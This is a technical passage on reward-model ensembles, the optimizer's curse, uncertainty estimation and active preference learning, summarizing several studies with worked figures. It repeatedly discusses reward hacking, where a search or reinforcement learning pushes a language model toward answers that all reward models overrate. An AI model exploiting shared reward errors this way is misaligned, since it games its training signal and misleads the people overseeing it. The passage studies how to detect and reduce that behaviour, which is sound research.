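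| Ensemble | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Five models, correlation 0.5 | 2.35 | 1.19 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited models, correlation 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.02 | 2.05 |
| Five independent models | 1.36 | 0.46 | 2.29 |

A perfect judge would pick answers with an average quality of 2.51. The bound is loose, but it ranks the ensembles in the same order as the exact averages. It also rises by only 41% when the number of answers goes from 100 to 10,000.

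In this bell-curve model, the spread of the five scores is independent of their mean, so searching for the answer with the highest mean doesn't change how much the scores are expected to disagree. Yet five-sixths of the chosen answer's overstatement is error that the scores share.

Real reward models can behave differently. In Coste and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, training on the ensemble's mean score made its members disagree more. Unfamiliar answers may increase both the errors that the models share and the errors that differ between them. If so, penalizing disagreement would also discourage some answers that all the models overrate.

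The bound also applies to a search that uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, but only if the errors still average zero given all the information available to the search. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the language model towards answers that the whole ensemble overrates.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate leads to disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 too high. The average disappointment falls to 0.54 if the true values are 1 apart, and to 0.07 if they are 3 apart, because the best option then has the highest estimate 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith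 and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper gave 0.22 for options that are 1 apart.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, identifies the paper's remedy as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. The remedy makes the same adjustment for noise as a correct posterior mean, but an ensemble's disagreement gives a wrong estimate of that noise.

For the five models with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score across answers is 1.6. A developer who relies on the models' disagreement would estimate that only 0.1 of this is error and attribute the other 1.5 to true quality. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 3.17, and correcting for the estimated error lowers this to 2.97. The answer's true quality is 1.98 on average, so most of the overstatement remains.

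Fresh data may not expose a shared error either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst models how an outcome depends on a treatment level between 0 and 1, but the true curve has a shape the model cannot represent. If the best level is 0.9, the fitted model recommends 1 and predicts 95% of the best achievable outcome, but the actual outcome is zero. The case has the usual safeguards, such as an accurate and calibrated model, random assignment of treatments, and separate samples for fitting and evaluation. A second model of the same form would make the same recommendation.

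### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles drawn from five public reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. Two small language models generated up to 32 answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model based on Llama served as a proxy for true quality. Measured against this proxy, an ensemble of four models from all three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models.

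With 32 answers per prompt, the overstatement was smaller with an ensemble of four models than with one DeBERTa model. It fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best available answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. Part of the change could come from which models joined the ensemble rather than how many there were.

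A second test removed this problem by trying all 31 combinations of the five models on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. On average, ensembles of five chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. They also overestimated the chosen answer's quality by less. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems. Choosing by the minimum score or penalising disagreement raised this to 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. A perfect judge choosing from the same candidate answers would have reached 36.7%.

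The language model in this test was very weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct. The experiment is therefore better evidence that averaging helps a little than that no better rule exists.

### Two outside standards

A separate reward model is an imperfect substitute for true quality. If it has its own random error, subtracting its score from every ensemble member's score adds the same error to all of them, which can't be distinguished from error the members already shared. The figure of 1.5 independent models may therefore be too low.

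Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside standards, which they call anchors. Let ē be the error of the ensemble's mean score, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two anchors. Comparing the ensemble with each anchor gives the differences ē − η₁ and ē − η₂. If the three errors are independent and average zero, then

E[(ē − η₁)(ē − η₂)] = Var(ē)

because all the other products average zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, one anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

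The method needs anchors that don't share the ensemble's mistakes. Suppose five models with a correlation of 0.5 share a bias towards long answers, and both anchors have the same bias. The bias cancels out of both differences, and the estimated variance drops from 0.6 to 0.1, which understates the uncertainty just as disagreement does.

Independent anchors are hard to find for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as anchors, and the two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On a programming test, all of the language model's programs failed, so even an exact check gave no way to tell better answers from worse ones.

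They also tried to turn the two-anchor estimate into a guaranteed limit on overstatement, using the answer checker and a reward model as anchors on the mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the median estimated variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the limits were no tighter than those implied by the range of the scores. A useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

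*Whether or Where?* (2026) makes more limited use of outside evidence. It estimates how true utility relates to score rank on an audit set, then uses that estimate to decide whether to limit how many answers a search considers.

### Does disagreement predict error?

Disagreement could still identify many of the answers that an ensemble misjudges, even if it misses errors that all the models share. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They built each ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random output layer, and fine-tuned it on its own random half of the data.

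They first used the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to learn from. They trained a reward model with 417 million parameters on up to 4,096 human labels, selecting the pairs estimated to be most informative from random batches. One method chose the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most, another chose those for which the model's prediction was least certain, and a third used the preferences predicted by a randomly chosen ensemble member. Over five training runs, none did significantly better than picking pairs at random, although actively choosing comparisons has brought large gains in other settings.

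This could have happened because all the pairs were about equally informative. To test the uncertainty estimates directly, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on all the human data and used it to generate labels for new ensembles. They knew the oracle's exact choice probabilities, so they could measure each ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and peaked at 0.36 for ensembles of 42. Even at that peak, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variance in error (0.36 squared).

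The ensembles' average predictions were nevertheless well calibrated, so pairs with a predicted probability of 70% went the predicted way about 70% of the time. This does not show which individual predictions are wrong, because the result would be the same if half of those pairs had a real probability of 90% and the other half 50%.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggest that ensembles of thousands might give adequate estimates. But according to Afrin and Shihab's formulas, adding members only improves the estimate of individual error, so it cannot reveal a mistake that all members inherit from the pretrained model. The test would also have missed any mistake that the oracle shared with the ensembles. Gleave and Irving studied only summaries, and other tasks might give better results.

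Some ensembles have even less variety because all their scores come from one reward model. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (*Discretizing Reward Models*, 2026) averaged four scores from the same model, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time, a technique called dropout. They tested four reward models on questions with several equally good answers, measuring how well the scores separated good answers from bad ones and how often they treated equally good answers as equal. On the average of these two measures, the dropout ensemble did no better than the original score for any of the models, and for one it did clearly worse, at 63.3 compared with 69.2.

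On a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one of these reward models gave Novak Djokovic a score of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both answers are correct. It scored Jack Sock, an incorrect answer, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8. Viswanathan and colleagues could still use the variation between dropout runs for another purpose, which was to group answers with similar scores. When they gave each group a single reward, the average of the two measures rose for all four reward models.

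### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- An ensemble of 20 small output networks, which all read the same features from a frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight adapters, which change the language model's internal layers.
- Twenty dropout samples from a model trained with direct preference optimisation.
- A Bayesian output layer with a Laplace approximation.

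Each method gives an answer a score and a range. A prediction about two answers counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

ranking score = CT / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

Here A is overall accuracy, CT is the share of predictions that are confident and correct, and CF is the share that are confident and wrong. If A is 80%, CT is 60% and CF is 4%, the score is 0.60. At this accuracy, an extra confident mistake lowers the score 2.3 times as much as an extra confident correct prediction raises it. The researchers also checked whether the predicted probabilities, and their upper and lower limits, matched how often people preferred each answer.

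They trained the methods on three datasets with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, then tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for reward models. They started from general Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that another team had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs.

No method was consistently best. The Bayesian output layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the small output networks on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from a general model, but improved greatly when they started from one already trained on preferences. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute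 to overconfidence.

RewardBench's labels come from outside the ensemble, so this comparison can detect confident mistakes that all the members share. But it covers only a fixed set of answers, not answers that a search has selected for their high scores. The researchers deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the results don't show which method would best prevent reward hacking. A better starting model also doesn't make the members more diverse, because all 20 output networks still use the same features, including any that reflect a bias in the 26 million pairs.

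### Sources of real diversity

To reveal a shared error, an ensemble needs members that don't all inherit it. Suppose half of each model's error variance is individual, and the rest comes from pretraining (0.2), the raters (0.2) and the assumed formula for human choice (0.1). Making each source independent for every member would change an ensemble of five as follows:

| What differs between members | Variance of the mean's error | Effective number of models |
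|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Also pretraining | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Also raters | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Also the model of human choice | 0.20 | 5 |

The numbers are invented, but the order of the rows matches what developers can most easily change. Separate pretraining helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments but did not eliminate reward hacking. Gleave and Irving expect a trade-off, because fine-tuning on little data works well only when a model stays close to its pretrained starting point, which keeps the ensemble members alike. They suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, which could be worthwhile even if each is less accurate. Five models with fully independent errors would beat five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, unless each independent model had more than three times the error variance.

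Reward models with different names and developers are not necessarily independent. Afrin and Shihab cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, provided only about two independent votes. By the formula for the effective number of votes, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Adding raters won't help with a bias that most raters share, such as a preference for confident prose, but a program that checks the answers might.

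Ensembles rarely vary the model of human choice. In the earlier driving game, a learner that assumed raters add up the points within each clip valued a coin at −5, while one that assumed they look ahead to the goal could recover the true value of 1. Five copies of the first learner would agree on −5, whereas an ensemble with one learner of each kind would disagree by six points. Its average of −2 would still be wrong, but the developer could use the disagreement to decide what to ask the raters.

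## How much human feedback does a model of uncertainty save?

When two reward hypotheses disagree about the value of a coin, a developer can see what to ask the raters next. A single reward model doesn't provide this guidance, because a prediction near 50% can mean either that the raters are known to be indifferent or that there is too little evidence to tell what they prefer.

### Two kinds of close call

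Suppose a learner has two equally likely reward hypotheses and can ask a rater about one of four pairs of answers. The percentages are the chance that the rater picks the first answer in the pair:

| Pair | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Average | Variance | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content, different wording | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Brief or detailed | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 |
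| Polite or rude | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| With or without an example | 99% | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

A learner that has only the averages can look for pairs with a prediction near 50%. It can't distinguish the first pair from the second, and it ranks the first above the fourth, although it would learn nothing from answers about the first. If raters are indifferent, the prediction stays at 50% after every answer, so the learner may keep selecting the same pair.

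A learner that has both hypotheses can choose the pair on which they disagree most:

maximise Var_r[P(A preferred to B | r)], with r drawn from the posterior

A closely related rule maximises the expected information gain, shown in the last column:

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction under each r)

Here H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how unpredictable the rater's choice is, and the second subtracts the part that would remain if the learner knew the reward function. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues point out in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) that a learner using only the first term seeks out questions with noisy answers.

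The two rules can rank questions differently. Predictions of 40% and 60% on one question have the same variance as predictions of 1% and 21% on another, but an answer to the second question provides three times as much information.

### A tenfold saving at Google DeepMind

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) applied the variance rule to Gemma, a 9-billion-parameter language model. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input called an epistemic index and computes a different reward function for each value of the index. Each function serves as one hypothesis.

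They built it by adding 100 small output heads to an ordinary reward model, which increased the number of parameters by less than 5%. Each head combines a network with fixed random weights and one that learns from the raters' choices. The second network can learn to offset the first on answers like those in the data, so the heads come to agree. On unfamiliar answers, the heads still disagree because their fixed networks differ.

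For each prompt, Gemma generated sixteen responses, which make 120 possible pairs. A simulated rater then chose between the two responses in the pair with the greatest variance across the 100 heads. After every 64 choices, the researchers updated both the reward model and the language model. They measured progress by how strongly the simulated rater preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

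With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. In offline training, the original model writes all the responses, and the researchers fit the reward model once before training the language model.

### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty?

The offline method differs from the full method in more than its lack of an uncertainty measure, so Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate methods. Periodic training collects 25,600 choices at a time and retrains after each round. Online training updates both models after every 64 choices, as the full method does, but picks two of the sixteen responses at random.

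Online training needed a change of its own. Earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. When the language model learns from a pair of responses, the strength of the push towards response Y is

P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

Without the "affirmative nudge" ε, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. The nudge is a small positive number that slightly raises both values. It prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate, and it is unrelated to uncertainty.

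The online method and the full method both include the nudge, so the gap between their curves is the best measure of what uncertainty contributes. Online training did much better than offline training, and the full method did better still. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, also notes that periodic and online training helped but did not match the full method. The tenfold figure is therefore the combined effect of online learning, the nudge and the choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues say online learning and uncertainty each bring "enormous gains", but they don't give a separate multiple for either. They put the gains in earlier work on active exploration at two to five times.

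Some of the benefit of the variance rule may come from choosing responses that differ. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral." They had not yet learned from any choices, so their disagreement came from random networks applied to Gemma's features. Responses with different meanings have different features, and random networks tend to score them further apart. None of the four methods picked the two least similar responses, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain that rule would achieve.

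The uncertainty also affects only the choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues train the language model on a separate point estimate of the reward, from an extra head that learns like an ordinary reward model. This fits the earlier result that a point estimate, if it is the posterior mean, is enough for acting but not for deciding what to ask. It also means the study doesn't test whether uncertainty prevents reward hacking.

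### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect their method to match, with a million labels, what offline training would achieve with a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

A larger b means faster improvement. For the saving to grow from 10 times at 20,000 choices to 1,000 times at a million, the new method's b must be about 2.2 times the offline method's. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230 times. A billion labels is also 5,000 times the 200,000 in the offline comparison.

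The formula assumes that every method approaches a win rate of 100%, but in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, win rates appeared to level off below that. They attributed this to the limited capacity of the reward model, in which they trained only a small network on top of fixed features. The new method adjusts the whole model, so its win rate may level off at a higher point, though possibly still below 100%.

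### Informative questions and useful ones

That earlier study, by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, is a better test of uncertainty itself. They left the language model unchanged and compared four ways of choosing two responses from Gemini Nano, a small model:

- Passive sampling takes two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses that a point estimate scores highly.
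- "Infomax" applies the variance rule to an ensemble of ten small networks.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes its favourite of 100 responses, then draws again until it has a different favourite.

Double Thompson sampling matched the performance from 30,000 passively collected choices with only about a tenth as many. Boltzmann exploration was the best of the tested methods that used a point estimate, but it still did much worse than double Thompson sampling.

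The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it seeks information even when that information doesn't help find good responses. For example, a learner may know that two responses are both poor but not which is worse. The variance rule may ask about them, although the answer wouldn't help the learner choose the best response. Double Thompson sampling would skip them, because no plausible hypothesis ranks either one first. The variance rule may have worked better in the 2026 study because the language model kept improving, so fewer of the candidate responses were poor.

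The ensemble was hardly better than the point estimate at predicting individual choices, but it was much better at predicting several choices together. Joint predictions differ depending on whether a choice is hard to predict because raters are indifferent or because the learner is uncertain what they prefer. If all its hypotheses imply that raters are indifferent, the learner predicts that two raters will agree half the time. If it has two equally likely hypotheses, which give one answer a 90% and a 10% chance, it predicts that they will agree 82% of the time, although it can't predict on which answer.

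A learner can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how well past comparisons cover the difference between two responses. If ψ is a list of numbers describing that difference, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + Σ ψₛψₛᵀ, summed over past comparisons

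With λ = 1, a difference of length 1 that raters have never judged has an uncertainty of 1, and one that they have judged 99 times has an uncertainty of 0.1. The method adds this uncertainty to a response's estimated chance of winning, so the language model tries unfamiliar responses. Ensembles used against reward hacking do the opposite and penalize uncertainty. Both can be reasonable, because a rater can correct an overrated response during data collection but not after training has ended.

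### Asking about reward functions

A learner can also ask a designer to compare reward functions. In inverse reward design, the designer writes a single reward function, which gives little information about the options it ranks lower. Mindermann and colleagues give the example of Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward function correctly ranks a $7 daytime nonstop flight highest, but she forgot to include a penalty for overnight flights, so her assistant later books one.

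The active version shows Alice a few reward functions and asks which leads to the best choice. One reward function might lead to a $6 overnight flight and another to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but her answer reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight. The method chooses each set of reward functions by expected information gain.

In simulations with a million candidate reward functions and 20 questions, this method substantially outperformed both random questions and ordinary inverse reward design. Its advantage over random questions grew over time, probably because random questions seldom address the little uncertainty that remains. The agent planned with the posterior mean, so here too the full posterior helped by improving the choice of questions.

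Choosing among reward functions can't reveal the value of something that is missing from the training environment, such as lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) therefore shows the designer new environments, chosen to best distinguish between the remaining reward hypotheses.

### Why have some studies found little or no saving?

Gleave and Irving found no significant benefit from choosing which summaries people should compare. This may be because they used far fewer labels than Dwaracherla and colleagues, whose savings appeared to grow with the amount of feedback. Gleave and Irving's ensembles also lacked the fixed random networks that keep the predictions of Asghari and colleagues' heads different from one another.

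The rule for choosing questions also matters. Zhou and Biyik tested five ways of representing uncertainty on simulated robot tasks, with 60 questions per task. Information gain was the only rule that worked at least as well as random choice for all five. Choosing by disagreement, or by entropy, which favours close calls, did worse than random choice for at least one. Better reward learning didn't guarantee better robot performance, since agents trained on rewards from all five methods performed similarly.

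The studies also differ in who answered the questions. In both Google DeepMind studies, a reward model trained on human data answered them, choosing according to the Bradley-Terry formula that the learner also assumed. Mindermann and colleagues' simulated designer likewise had exactly the β that the learner assumed. Noise alone can't explain why human labels gave worse results, because Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator was also noisy, though its noise had the form that the learner assumed. Given the same question twice, the simulator repeated its answer only 62% of the time on average.

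There is much less evidence from people. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd-sourced annotators, none of the five methods predicted the labels well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differing preferences among the annotators. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests an uncertainty-based rule on real preference datasets. A fixed dataset can show which existing comparisons are worth labelling, but not how people would judge new answers chosen by a learner. The tenfold saving is therefore well supported for simulated raters but has not been tested with live ones.

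### Directed questions with the wrong model

A learner that chooses its own questions can correct some of the errors that a wrong model causes. In the earlier chatbot example, the learner came to favour the dangerous answer because so few comparisons involved safety. If it had chosen its own questions, it would have started with safety, because the variance between its two hypotheses was 46 times as large on safety as on tone. About five answers would typically have made it 99% sure of the hypothesis that ranked the safe answer higher.

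This works only if at least one hypothesis is right about the issue. Mindermann and colleagues gave one learner hypotheses in which reward was always a weighted sum of features, although the true reward also depended on combinations of features. After asking its questions, the learner had little uncertainty left but performed badly in new environments. Such a learner has no reason to ask about a pair if all its hypotheses make the same wrong prediction about it. Asking about some randomly chosen pairs can check those predictions too.

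Directed questions may also be harder for people to answer. Mindermann and colleagues note that it can be difficult to judge between two very different but flawed behaviours. Suppose one of a learner's two hypotheses predicts that a rater will pick A 90% of the time and the other predicts 10%, but the question is so confusing that the real rates are 60% and 40%. The learner would calculate that the answer provides 0.53 bits of information on average, when it provides only 0.03. It would also multiply its odds by 9 instead of 1.5, so one answer would raise its confidence from 50% to 90% when it should rise only to 60%. A rule that prefers such questions would direct the most effort to those where the model of the rater is least accurate.

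Choosing whom to ask relies even more on that model. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) shows that a less rational rater can be more informative, because the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of a reward gap. For example, a rater with β = 1 picks A over B 62% of the time if A is worth 0.5 points more, and 95% if A is worth 3 points more.

Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows each rater's β. If the gap is really 0.5 and the rater's β is 5, the rater picks A 92% of the time. After about 20 comparisons, a learner that assumes a β of 1 will typically be 99% sure that the gap is 3 points.
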